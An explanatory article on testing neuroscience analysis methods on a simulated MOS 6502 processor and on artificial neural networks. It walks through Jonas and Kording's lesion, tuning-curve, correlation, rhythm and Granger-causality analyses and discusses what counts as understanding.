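# Neuroscience analysis methods applied to artificial neural networks and microprocessors

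## The borrowed methods and what counts as understanding

Neuroscientists study brains by damaging parts of them, recording single cells, comparing patterns of activity and mapping the wiring. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried the same methods on machines. Most of these machines have been artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognition and chatbots, but one famous study used a microprocessor, the chip that does a computer's calculating. An experimenter can read the state of every part of such a machine at every moment and change any part. If people designed the machine, the experimenter can also look up how it works. Machine-learning researchers hope the methods will explain their networks. Neuroscientists also want to learn how far they can trust their own tools.

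Jonas and Kording (2017) set off much of the present argument with *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They ran standard neuroscience analyses on a simulated MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The results looked much like brain data but did not explain how the chip computes. How to interpret this depends on what the methods are meant to show and what would have counted as an explanation.

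### Neurons, artificial neurons and transistors

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons through contacts called synapses, often thousands of them. Some signals make the cell more likely to fire and others make it less likely. If the first kind outweighs the second by enough, the cell fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike along its output fibre to other cells. An electrode next to the cell picks up these spikes.

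An artificial neuron is a piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and puts the total through a simple function:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is a constant. The function *f* often keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 0, the total is −2 and the output is 0. Raising the second weight to 0.5 makes the output 2.5. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the whole network performs its task. The resemblance to biology is deliberate. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, traces the artificial neuron to the physiology of real ones, and the layout of many image-recognising networks to cells in the cat's visual cortex.

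A transistor is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage on one of them controls whether current can pass between the other two. A few transistors make a logic gate, such as the NAND gate, whose output is off only when both of its inputs are on. Several gates make a circuit that adds two binary digits, and a row of those circuits adds whole numbers.

Each of these three things can serve as the *unit* of a study, the smallest part the study treats as an element. They have some similarities. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) compared a formula for filtering an image with a piece of retina that roughly carries it out and a silicon chip built to do the same, and called the three similar at the most general level of description. Jonas and Kording add that brains and processors both consist of many simple, stereotyped units in partly specialised modules, and that both can route information flexibly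 and hold it over time.

Brains and microprocessors are less alike in detail. The human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, which behave partly at random, while Jonas and Kording describe the 6502 as having a single type of transistor, which is deterministic. Marr estimated that a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as cells, whereas a conventional computer has roughly as many connections as gates. Nerve fibres grow one by one in three dimensions, but engineers have to lay wires more or less flat. An artificial neuron is somewhere between a biological neuron and a transistor. It sums many inputs as a biological neuron does, but it usually outputs a plain number instead of spikes, and the same inputs always give the same output.

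### The four methods

To *lesion* a system is to disable a part and see what fails. Machine-learning papers call this ablation. The classic case dates from 1861, when the French physician Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had lost almost all speech except the syllable "tan" and found damage in the left frontal lobe. In a small nervous system, losing one cell can be enough to change behaviour markedly, and Jonas and Kording give the example of H1, a neuron in the fly. If a function fails after a lesion, we can infer that the part was necessary for it, at least in that system and under those conditions. This doesn't show that the function resides in the part, and much of the trouble in the later cases starts when researchers conclude that it does.

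A *tuning curve* plots a unit's average activity against some property of the stimulus or the output. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the cat's visual cortex while showing the animal bars of light, and found cells that fired strongly for a bar at one angle and hardly at all for a bar at right angles to it. The tuning curve of such a cell peaks at its preferred angle. The recording alone shows only a correlation, but researchers usually infer from it that the cell represents the angle of edges and that the brain uses its signal for that purpose. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment that tested this kind of inference by finding small groups of similarly tuned neurons in a swimming animal and destroying them with a laser. The effects varied widely among groups tuned to movement. The animal swam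 more often after losing one area thought to be important for swimming.

*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, compares two systems by checking whether pairs of stimuli that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. The experimenter shows both systems the same pictures and measures how much each system's activity differs between each pair of pictures. This gives one table of differences per system, and the tables can be compared even if the systems have no units in common. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues did this with 92 pictures, using brain scans of people and electrode recordings from monkeys. In a region of visual cortex that both species have, the two tables largely matched, with animate things grouped apart from inanimate ones. The method is meant to show that two systems organise their information similarly, but it doesn't show how either system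 arrives at that organisation.

The last method, connectomics, produces a *connectome*, a complete map of which units connect to which. For a chip, the equivalent is the netlist. The standard example is the wiring of *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons, which John White and colleagues published in 1986. A connectome shows which units can influence which others directly, and so rules out many explanations of how the system works. A more ambitious hope is to infer the system's function from the map. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues point out that three decades after the worm's map appeared, the link between the worm's structure and its behaviour was still frustratingly incomplete.

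### Lazebnik's radio

The idea of testing such methods on a machine owes much to *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), a satire about cell biology. Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, when the field was producing about 10,000 papers a year. He complained that the more facts biologists collected about a process, the less they seemed to understand it, and he suspected that their approach was at fault. A school mathematics teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to fix a broken transistor radio. The radio had about a hundred components, roughly the number of molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway.

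The biologists obtain funds for many identical working radios. They open them, sort the parts by shape and colour, and publish on whether repainting a part affects the music. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios at close range with metal particles and keep those that malfunction. The shooting parodies random mutation, a standard way to find genes. A lucky researcher finds a wire that stops the music when removed and names it the Serendipitously Recovered Component, or Src. The wire leads to a long extendable object, which is named the Most Important Component, or Mic. A student in another laboratory then shows that some radios play perfectly well without Mic and need a graphite object instead, the Really Important Component, or Ric. The two camps fight until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object matters, and it is named the Undoubtedly Most Important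 Component, or U-Mic.

An engineer would probably guess that the radio has two aerials for different wavebands and a band selector. None of the biologists' findings is false, but they named the parts according to how badly the radio played without them, and you could learn every name without finding out that a radio receives radio waves.

Lazebnik then asks whether this knowledge would let anyone repair the radio. Sometimes it would. If a component is black and smells burnt, but the same component is red in a working radio, replacing it will probably fix the problem. But a radio also has tunable parts, and it can fall silent because several of them are slightly off. That fault doesn't show in how the parts look or connect, and Lazebnik thinks his biologists would have almost no chance of fixing it, though a trained repairman could. He attributes the difference to language. An engineer's circuit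 diagram follows fixed rules and gives the key quantities of each component, while a biologist's diagram puts a favourite protein in the middle with arrows to everything else.

The radio experiments were imaginary, and an analogy can't show that real biology fares as badly. The essay contributed the form of the test, which neuroscientists also imagined applying to computers. Jonas and Kording list earlier versions going back to an article by Bartlett Mel in 2000. In the fullest version, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014), researchers fit an EEG cap to a motherboard, take thermal images of its parts, push an electrode into the processor and examine a hundred computers damaged with hammers, but they don't find out how a computer works.

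### Repair, replacement and Marr's levels

We need a standard for understanding to judge that the researchers in these stories failed. The feeling of having understood can't be that standard, because it can also accompany a mistake. Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding.

Lazebnik's standard is that you understand a system if you can fix it when it breaks. This test is practical, and it is hard to pass without understanding the system if the faults are varied enough. Fixing a single fault is weaker evidence, because a person can replace a burnt component without any idea of what it does. Krakauer and colleagues argue more generally that knowing how to intervene in a system is different from understanding it.

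Another standard for understanding a component is being able to replace it. Jonas and Kording describe this as knowing the inputs, the outputs and the transformation between them so accurately that a synthetic component could take over from the original. Some neuroengineers are already pursuing this for the senses and for memory. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, similarly call for the whole field to build models that can perform cognitive tasks. Replacement requires more precision than repair, but it can be achieved by blind copying. Someone who reproduced every transistor of a chip from photographs would have a working substitute, even without knowing what an adder is. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*, a study of the circuit that tracks a fruit fly's heading, likewise distinguishes simulating a circuit, which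 can reveal what it computes, from understanding how its components interact to do so.

Marr's standard is the one neuroscientists cite most. It asks for an account at three levels, which Marr explained with a supermarket cash register:

- **The problem.** What does the device compute, and why that? The register adds. It adds because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and a refund cancels a purchase. Together these conditions define addition, so no other operation would do.
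- **The algorithm.** How does the device represent its inputs and outputs, and by what steps does it get from one to the other? The register might use ordinary decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry. Thirty-seven is 37 in that notation, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and a procedure that suits one notation may be hopeless in another.
- **The implementation.** What physically carries out the steps? A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register's wires and transistors.

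The levels constrain one another only loosely, so an answer at one seldom determines the answers at the others. This matters for the borrowed methods because most of them collect data at the lowest level. Connectomes and lesions concern physical parts, while tuning curves and RSA give hints about representation. Marr accepted that recordings from neurons could provide such hints, but he urged extreme caution in inferring an algorithm from the recordings, particularly before one knows what the system needs to compute. He compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand a bird's flight by studying only its feathers, a comparison that Krakauer and colleagues take up.

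Not every experiment has to cover all three levels. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) separates an early stage of research, which narrows down where and when in the brain a computation takes place, from a later stage, which establishes how the parts produce it. By that standard, a lesion study succeeds if it correctly locates the computation, but presenting the location as the mechanism would be a mistake.

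### Testing a method on a known system

If a lesion study concludes that some region of a monkey's brain computes the speed of moving objects, neuroscientists can check this by recording from the region, tracing its connections or repeating the lesion in other animals. But these checks all rely on methods of the same family, and if those methods share a weakness, the results may agree and still be wrong. Neuroscientists lack *ground truth* for the brain, meaning what is already known for certain about how a system works. Engineered systems come with ground truth, so a researcher can apply a method to one as if ignorant of its design, then compare the answer with the design.

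Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009), in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, did this with a real device, a Lego robot steered by living neurons. Signals from the robot's left and right ultrasonic eyes stimulated a dish of cultured cortical cells at two different sites. A program used the order in which eight chosen neurons fired their first spikes to determine which side the nearest obstacle was on, and drove the wheels accordingly. The robot avoided obstacles throughout a run of 1,500 seconds. Because the team had written the program, they knew exactly which aspect of the neural activity controlled the steering.

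They then played the part of a neurophysiologist with a different hypothesis, that the information lies in the total number of spikes at each moment, regardless of which neurons produce them. They trained a standard classifier on these totals and tested it on new data, where it identified the correct eye about 90% of the time. Many researchers would report such a result in an animal as evidence for the neural code, but here that conclusion would be wrong. The totals did carry information about the obstacle, but the robot never used them, which they could tell only because they knew its design.

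From this kind of exercise, Lazebnik drew the stronger conclusion that an approach that does badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one. That holds only if the simple system meets the method's assumptions. A method that relies on some property of brains could fail on a radio because the radio lacks that property, and we would then learn little about brains from the failure.

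The amount of ground truth also varies between systems. Engineers can describe the 6502 at every level, from the layout of its silicon to the logic of its instructions. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, observe that the makers of a language model, a network trained to predict text, know its hardware, its sequence of matrix multiplications and its training objective, but that the procedure it has learned, Marr's middle level, remains largely obscure. Experimenters can still lesion any unit and record the exact effect, so they can test a proposed explanation with new experiments, although they have no blueprint to check it against. Lindsay, who favours trained networks as a testing ground, considers this ignorance an advantage. Someone who already knows that a chip contains an adder may read the adder into an ambiguous result and credit the method with finding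 it.

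## Lesions and tuning curves on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording ran seven kinds of analysis on their chip. Lesions and tuning curves examine one transistor at a time. The others examine the wiring or analyze the activity of many transistors together, by measuring correlations and rhythms or applying Granger causality and dimensionality reduction. The single-transistor experiments are the easiest to check, because an engineer can look up what each transistor does.

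The 6502 went on sale in 1975. The 6507, a version that is virtually identical inside but has a cheaper package, ran the Atari Video Computer System, a games console later renamed the 2600. Engineers had drawn the chip by hand, and Cox (2011) reports in *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* that the paper designs were long gone. Simulating the chip therefore required first recovering its circuit from a physical chip, much as anatomists recover the wiring of a nervous system.

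### Recovering and simulating the chip

James, Silverman and Silverman (2010), in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, describe how they did this. They photographed the surface of a chip through a microscope, stripped the chip down to its silicon, photographed it again and lined up the two images. Then they traced the outline of every conducting region in every layer. They used a few geometric rules to work out the circuit from the outlines. For example, there is a transistor wherever a strip of polysilicon, which forms the control terminal, separates two regions of conducting silicon. They made 8 errors in more than 20,000 components and corrected all of them while still tracing.

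The resulting netlist had 3,510 transistors. The photographs could not capture another 1,018 transistors of a different kind, which are inferred from the circuit. These are pull-ups, each of which holds a wire at a high voltage unless something else connects it to ground. Jonas and Kording leave them out of their counts.

The same team also mapped the console's graphics chip, the Television Interface Adaptor, and simulated the two chips together. James (2014) gives a strong reason to trust the processor map in the notes to the simulator, *Sim2600*. Engineers loaded the map onto a reprogrammable chip and plugged the chip into the processor's socket in original Atari and Commodore machines, and the machines worked.

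The simulator tracks the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. No brain recording is nearly as complete. Jonas and Kording's optimised version ran only 1,000 processor cycles per second, while the console ran about 1.2 million, so simulating one second of a game took roughly twenty minutes.

Jonas and Kording used three games as the chip's "behaviours": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They simulated more than 250 frames of each, but the simulator had no joystick, so nobody played the games, and they describe what they captured as just booting. The simulator also came with Asteroids, which produces no picture because the program waits for someone to press the console's reset switch, and the simulator had no switches.

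### What an engineering student knows

The 6502 repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. It keeps the numbers it is working on in one-byte registers. Each is a row of eight storage circuits that together hold a whole number from 0 to 255. The main register is the accumulator. As masswerk's *6502 Instruction Set* explains, the accumulator typically supplies the first number in a calculation and receives the result. Two more registers, X and Y, are useful for counting and for stepping through tables.

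Suppose the next instruction is to add a number in memory to the number in the accumulator.

1. A counter holds the address of the instruction. The chip sends this address to memory and gets back a byte that stands for "add".
2. The decoder turns the byte into control signals. Each signal opens or closes a path on the chip, such as the one that carries a number from the accumulator to the arithmetic unit.
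3. The chip fetches the second number, and the arithmetic unit adds the two.
4. The sum goes into the accumulator, and the chip moves on to the next instruction.

An engineer can follow the addition down to single transistors. The arithmetic unit adds bytes with a row of eight one-bit adders. Each adder takes one binary digit from each number, *A* and *B*, and a carry from the adder to its right. It produces one digit of the sum, *S*, and a carry for the adder to its left:

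$$S = A \oplus B \oplus C_{in}$$

$$C_{out} = 1 \text{ if at least two of } A, B \text{ and } C_{in} \text{ are } 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The symbol ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". Adding 1 and 1 with no incoming carry gives a digit of 0 and a carry of 1, which is two in binary. The carry may have to pass through all eight one-bit adders before the sum is complete. NESdev Wiki's *Incrementers and adders*, part of a reference site for programmers of a Nintendo console built around the 6502, describes a common way to speed this up in chips of this kind. Every other one-bit adder passes on the opposite of the carry, which saves a gate each time. So even within one eight-bit adder, a high voltage on a carry wire can mean "carry" at one bit and "no carry" at the next.

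The adders are made of gates such as NAND. In a NAND gate, a pull-up holds the output wire at a high voltage, which counts as 1. Two transistors in series connect that wire to ground, so current can flow to ground and bring the output down to 0 only when both are on.

Jonas and Kording took this layered account, from the instruction cycle down to the transistors, as their standard for a satisfying answer. The account holds for any program. The processor carries out the instructions in the Donkey Kong cartridge with the same circuits it would use for a spreadsheet.

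### Lesioning every transistor

Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. They then started each game and counted it as lost if the system failed to draw the first frame. With 3,510 transistors and three games, there were 10,530 combinations.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors | Share of 3,510 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops all three games | 1,560 | 44.4% |
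| Stops two games | 200 | 5.7% |
| Stops one game | 186 | 5.3% |
| Stops no game | 1,565 | 44.6% |

The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so the published figures contain a small error that doesn't affect the argument.

For about 89% of the transistors, a lesion either made no difference to any game or stopped all of them. Jonas and Kording compare the damaging lesions to lethal alleles, gene variants that kill the organism. The comparison especially suits the 1,560 transistors whose lesions stopped every game. If the chip can't fetch or decode instructions, no program will start, and researchers can't tell from the failure which of the many necessary steps went wrong.

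The 1,565 apparently harmless lesions are also hard to interpret, because some circuits had little or nothing to do in this experiment. The 6507's interrupt lines, which on a 6502 let other devices interrupt a running program, are permanently inactive. The chip also has separate circuitry, described in NESdev Wiki's *6502 datapath*, for correcting the results of decimal arithmetic. A program that does no decimal arithmetic doesn't need it. Damage to such circuits can go unnoticed until a different program runs.

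A researcher trying to find what each part does would be most interested in the 186 transistors whose loss stopped only one game. A brain region in an animal would look like a discovery if its loss abolished one behaviour and spared two others.

### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording call the finding grossly misleading, after first suggesting that there might be a Donkey Kong transistor or a Space Invaders transistor. The transistors carry out simple functions that any program can use, and they give the full adder as an example. A worked example shows how part of an adder could end up on the list for a single game.

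The 6502 has one eight-bit arithmetic unit, and NESdev Wiki's *CPU addressing modes* explains that the chip uses it for addresses as well as for ordinary sums. A program often keeps a table in memory and puts the position of the entry it wants in the X register. To find the entry, the chip adds X to the table's starting address. An address takes two bytes, a high byte that gives the number of a 256-location block and a low byte that gives the place within the block. The arithmetic unit adds X to the low byte, and if the result is more than 255, the chip also has to carry 1 to the high byte.

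Suppose Donkey Kong has a table starting at location 5,360, which is place 240 in block 20, and the program needs entry 20. The low bytes, 240 and 20, add up to 260, which is place 4 with a carry, so the chip should read place 4 in block 21, location 5,380. If a transistor in the carry circuit is forced on so that the carry stays at 0, the chip instead reads place 4 in block 20, 256 locations too early. If the byte there sends the program to the wrong instruction, the first frame may never appear.

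Space Invaders and Pitfall may have similar tables that start at place 16 of a block. Entry 20 would then be at place 36, so there would be no carry to lose. If nothing else in their start-up code needs that carry, both games would start normally. A separate counter steps through the instructions, so the program can still advance despite the fault in the arithmetic unit.

This transistor helps to pass on a carry, and it does the same job in every program. The experiment would correctly list it as one that only Donkey Kong needs, since that game can't start with the transistor stuck on, but this doesn't mean the transistor is *for* Donkey Kong. If the programmer had put the Donkey Kong table at place 16 and the Pitfall table at place 240, the same lesion on the same chip would have revealed a "Pitfall transistor". Adding a fourth game with a table that crossed a block boundary would have moved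 the transistor into the group whose lesions stop two games.

The chip dates from 1975 and Donkey Kong from 1981, so the chip's designers can't have made any part of it for the game.

The wording of the false conclusion changed between the preprint and the published paper. In the May 2016 preprint, Jonas and Kording wrote that one might think these transistors "uniquely responsible" for a game, which became "uniquely necessary" in the published version. "Necessary" is safer because it doesn't imply that the transistors themselves perform the function. "Uniquely" is still a problem because it depends entirely on which other games the experimenters happened to try.

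Disabling a transistor has eight possible outcomes, because each of the three games can either run or fail. Unless the games use the chip in exactly the same way, some of its thousands of transistors will matter for only one game. Finding 186 such transistors is therefore not evidence that the chip has parts specialised for particular games.

The psychologist Richard Gregory described a related error in an interview for Web of Stories, again using a radio. If removing a part makes the radio howl, the error is to conclude that the part's function was to suppress howling. The howl comes from how the remaining parts behave without it. Likewise, the blank screen after a lesion results from running a program written for a working adder on a faulty one.

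### What the lesion test could detect

Some of the trouble comes from this particular experiment rather than from lesions in general. Jonas and Kording write of "removing" and "eliminating" transistors, but they forced them on, and the two kinds of damage can have opposite effects. In a NAND gate with inputs *A* and *B*, a lesion of the transistor that *A* controls gives these outputs:

| *A* | *B* | Intact gate | Transistor forced on | Transistor removed |
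|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

If the transistor is forced on, the gate gives a wrong answer only when *A* is 0 and *B* is 1; if it is removed, only when both are 1. A program that never produces the first combination would run correctly with the transistor forced on but might fail with it removed. So the 1,565 "harmless" transistors are those that could be stuck on without breaking any of the three games, and some of them may still be necessary.

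Forcing a part on can also disrupt work in which the part normally has no role. The 6502's registers share a set of wires called a bus, and transistors connect a register to the bus only when an instruction calls for it. If a transistor connecting register X to the bus is stuck on, X can interfere whenever another register uses the same wire, even in a program that never reads X. Removing that transistor would harm only programs that read X. The nearest equivalent in an animal would be an electrode that stimulates a cell without pause, and nobody would expect that to have the same effect as killing the cell. Jonas and Kording did not repeat the experiment with the transistors off, so it is unknown how many of the 1,560 fatal lesions stop the games in this way.

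The pass mark was also crude. According to James, the first visible pixels often appear only after the processor has run for 10,000 half-cycles, when the program has cleared part of its memory and sent a few synchronising signals to the television. That would take about four milliseconds on a real console. A lesion that left this routine intact could pass even if it would have ruined the game a minute later. The first-frame rule also didn't distinguish a correct picture from a scrambled one. An experimenter would have learned much more from the same lesions by scoring which pixels were wrong, or at which instruction the program first went wrong.

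This also affects how to interpret the label "Donkey Kong transistor". The lesion test compared the start-up routines of three games and did not cover gameplay. Those routines may differ for reasons that have little to do with the games.

The most serious limitation is that starting a game mixes many computations. Even a short routine loads numbers, adds, compares, looks things up and jumps between instructions, and the outcome is a single yes or no. Jonas and Kording write that lesion studies would be far more meaningful if they could control the exact code the processor was executing, for instance by having it repeat one mathematical operation at every step. They kept to whole games because neuroscientists can't make an animal's brain run a single operation.

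It isn't hard to see how controlled code would help. Take the transistor in the carry circuit, and replace the games with four tiny programs whose correct results are known:

- Adding 1 and 2 still gives 3.
- Adding 240 and 20 should leave 4 in the accumulator and record a carry. The 4 is there, but the carry is missing.
- Comparing two bytes digit by digit, to find where both have a 1, works normally.
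- Copying a number from X into memory works normally.

Testing more sums would show that the failure occurs exactly when a total exceeds 255. This almost fully describes what the transistor does, and it comes from the same lesion that earlier made the transistor seem specific to Donkey Kong. The experimenter could also use it to predict which games will fail, given their code. Lesions that stop the chip from fetching instructions would still break all four programs, so the experimenter could recognise them and set them aside.

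Kording and Jonas made similar suggestions in the slides for a talk, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?* They identified the complex game as the problem and suggested using targeted instructions instead, with stimulation chosen so that each intervention affects only a few things. But an experimenter has to know the instructions to write programs with them, and someone who knows them already understands a good deal about the chip. Jonas and Kording also remark in the paper that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them.

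The lesion results are strong evidence against inferring a part's function from which whole behaviours fail without it, but much weaker evidence against combining lesions with precise tasks and a hypothesis. Even then, Jonas and Kording would not accept that locating a function explains it. They note that disabling the entire graphics chip might separate drawing the picture from the rest of the system, but they object to calling that understanding. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas described the gap between knowing that a broken transistor can stop a game and understanding how it helps to compute as "incredibly vast". The neuroscientist Anthony Zador agreed that this was the core problem in his field, where researchers can assign functions to areas of the brain without understanding how the brain computes.

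### Transistors tuned to brightness

Recording avoids the side effects of damage, since the chip runs normally throughout. To draw tuning curves, Jonas and Kording treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike. They chose this over the voltages on the chip's wires, which would have corresponded to the voltage across a neuron's membrane, because most methods for analysing neurons start from discrete spikes. The switching of ten transistors, plotted over time, looked surprisingly like recordings from brain cells.

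They also needed a property to plot the activity against. In Hubel and Wiesel's experiments it was the angle of a bar that the cat was looking at. The console had no input, so Jonas and Kording used its output, the brightness of the pixel that it had most recently displayed. For each pixel, they added up a transistor's spikes over the previous 100 time steps and called this its mean rate. Then they averaged over all pixels of the same brightness. In symbols, the tuning curve of transistor *i* at brightness *b* is

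$$r_i(b) = \frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{t\,:\,L(t)=b}\;\sum_{k=1}^{100} s_i(t-k)$$

Here *L*(*t*) is the brightness of the pixel displayed at step *t*, *N<sub>b</sub>* is the number of pixels with brightness *b*, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 at a step when the transistor switches on and 0 otherwise. Dividing by *N<sub>b</sub>* corrects for some brightnesses being more common than others. If a transistor had 9,000 spikes around 900 dark pixels and 3,000 around 100 bright ones, its rate would be 10 spikes per dark pixel and 30 per bright pixel, although most of its spikes occurred around dark pixels.

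A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to the pixel's brightness, and Jonas and Kording show five of them. Some had simple curves with a single peak, like that of a visual cortex cell that responds most to one angle, and others had more complicated curves. None of the five played a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness, although a neuroscientist who found such curves in an animal might well say that the units represent brightness.

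Jonas and Kording think the tuning probably comes from differences between stages of the game. The console's graphics chip can't store a whole image, so the processor has to supply new data while the television draws the picture line by line. On lines with a row of bright invaders, the program might keep looking up their shapes in a table, while on dark lines it mostly waits. The lookups use the adder, so its transistors would switch more often before bright pixels. Their tuning curves would rise with brightness, even though the transistors were only helping to compute memory addresses. If the programmer made the invaders dark on a bright background, the same transistors would become tuned to darkness.

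Marom and colleagues had met a similar problem with their robot, whose neurons carried information about obstacles that the steering never used. The chip's tuning may not even reflect a signal about brightness. A unit may have the same tuning curve whether it computes a quantity, receives the result, supplies something needed earlier, or is just active at the same time.

Here too, a better design would have removed some of the ambiguity. Hubel and Wiesel could choose which bar to show next, but the games fixed the order of the pixels, so brightness varied together with screen position and the stage of the program. Each game also used only a few colours, and so only a few levels of brightness. Jonas and Kording chose Space Invaders because it sampled those levels most evenly, but a smooth peak with adjustable height, position and width fits a handful of points fairly easily. They sorted the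 curves by eye and didn't estimate how many of the 3,510 transistors would appear strongly tuned if none had anything to do with brightness.

A lesion could have tested whether a tuned transistor sets the brightness of a pixel. If it does, disabling the transistor should change the brightness but not the shapes or positions on the screen. Jonas and Kording don't report this test for the five tuned transistors, and their all-or-nothing score for lesions would not have captured a change in brightness anyway.

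For tuning curves, they suggest in their slides running many programs and relating activity to the instructions instead of to the picture. Some parts of the decoder respond to particular instructions, so with enough different programs, their tuning curves should peak sharply at those instructions. The usual inference, that a unit signals what it is tuned to, would then be right. But someone who didn't know about instructions would have no reason to plot activity against them.

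## Whole-chip recordings and inferred causes

A tuning curve relates one transistor to the picture on the screen and leaves out the rest of the chip. Neuroscientists hope to learn more by recording many cells at once. Jonas and Kording searched their recordings of the chip for patterns in the firing of a group of transistors, rhythms in the average activity of a region, influences between regions, and a few signals that might summarise the whole chip.

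### Patterns across 64 transistors

The group analysis follows a well-known experiment on the retina. *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, by Schneidman, Berry and colleagues, describes how 40 cells in a salamander's retina responded to films of natural scenes. They divided the recording into 20-millisecond windows and wrote a 1 for each cell that fired in a window and a 0 for each cell that didn't, so the state of any ten cells became a "word" such as 1011001010. Most pairs of cells seemed nearly independent, with 90% of the correlations between −0.02 and 0.1 (0 means no linear relation and 1 means perfect agreement). But ten of the 40 cells fired in the same window several times a minute, which would have happened only about once every three weeks if all the cells had been independent.

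Weak correlations can have this effect because there are so many pairs. If each of *N* units has variance *v*, and every pair has correlation *c*, then the variance of the number of units active at once is

$$\text{Var} = Nv\,[1 + (N-1)c]$$

With 64 units and a correlation of only 0.05, the bracketed term equals 4.15. The total then fluctuates about twice as widely as it would if the units were independent, and large numbers of units fire together much more often.

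Jonas and Kording randomly chose 64 transistors that switched at close to the average rate and analysed their activity during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Most pairs showed little or no correlation. Jonas and Kording then shuffled the data in a way that would not have changed how many transistors switched on together if the transistors were independent. That number changed a great deal, which indicated strong correlations across the group. The retina shows the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong group correlations.

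Schneidman and colleagues also modeled the retina using only each cell's firing rate and the correlations between pairs. The model captured about 90% of the total correlation in groups of ten cells, and they suggested that the neural code might have error-correcting properties. Jonas and Kording did not report fitting such a model to the chip, so they reproduced only the first part of the retina result. Their result doesn't justify concluding that the 6502 corrects errors. The chip's correlations probably arise because all the transistors work in step with one clock and a single instruction makes many of them switch. Leen and Shea-Brown (2015), in *A Simple Mechanism for Beyond-Pairwise Correlations in Integrate-and-Fire Neurons*, found that a fluctuating input shared by simple model neurons is enough to produce strong group correlations, including some that a pairwise model can't capture.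 Strong group correlation is good evidence that something coordinates the units, but many different mechanisms could produce it.

### Regional averages and rhythms

An electrode in brain tissue also picks up a slower signal, the local field potential, which reflects the combined activity of many nearby cells. To imitate it, Jonas and Kording chose several places on the chip and added up the switching of the transistors around each one, with weights that decreased with distance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a millimetre. They smoothed the result over four time steps and measured how strongly it fluctuated at each frequency while the chip ran Donkey Kong.

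The power of the fluctuations roughly followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of frequency divided the power by about the same factor. Different regions of the chip also had rhythms at different frequencies. Brain signals have both properties. Neuroscientists have often taken the power law as a sign of self-organised criticality, a state in which a system keeps itself at the border between order and disorder. They have taken regional rhythms as clues to how brain regions compute and communicate.

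Neither interpretation fits the chip. Jonas and Kording call the particular frequencies and their locations epiphenomena, by-products of the computation that reveal little about the flow of information. A loop in a program is enough to produce a rhythm. If the processor repeats a loop of 20 clock cycles and uses the adder once each time, activity around the adder will have a rhythm with a period of 20 cycles. Adding a two-cycle instruction that does nothing to the loop would slow the rhythm by about 9%, although the chip and the program's result would stay the same.

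The 6502 does need one rhythm, its clock, to work. A frequency spectrum shows a peak both for a rhythm that drives the computation and for one that results from it, so an experimenter would have to change the rhythm and see what happens to tell which kind it is. The same experiment is possible in a brain, and Jonas and Kording note that some brain oscillations may also act as clocks.

The spectra also surprised them because they had expected a chip driven by a clock to show far sharper peaks. Researchers often attribute the mixture of frequencies in the brain to its variety of cells and chemical signals, but the chip produced a similarly rich mixture with a single type of transistor.

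### Granger causality between five regions

Neuroscientists use *Granger causality* to add direction to such recordings. It tests whether one signal's past improves the prediction of another signal's future. Jonas and Kording followed the procedure set out by Ding, Chen and Bressler, in *Granger Causality*. To test whether region *Y* influences region *X*, we fit two models. One predicts the present activity of *X* from its own past, and the other uses the past of both *X* and *Y*. If the variances of their errors are Σ₁ and Σ₂, the strength of the influence is

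$$F_{Y \to X} = \ln\frac{\Sigma_1}{\Sigma_2}$$

If the past of *Y* doesn't improve the prediction, the two variances are equal and *F* is 0. If it halves the error variance, *F* is ln 2, or about 0.69.

This test can give a false result when it uses only two signals. Suppose region *Z* drives *Y* after one step and *X* after three. The past of *Y* will then help to predict *X*, even though *Y* has no effect on it. Ding and colleagues also describe a conditional version, in which both models include the past of *Z*. If the past of *Y* still improves the prediction, the improvement can't be due to *Z*, but this works only if the experimenter has recorded *Z*.

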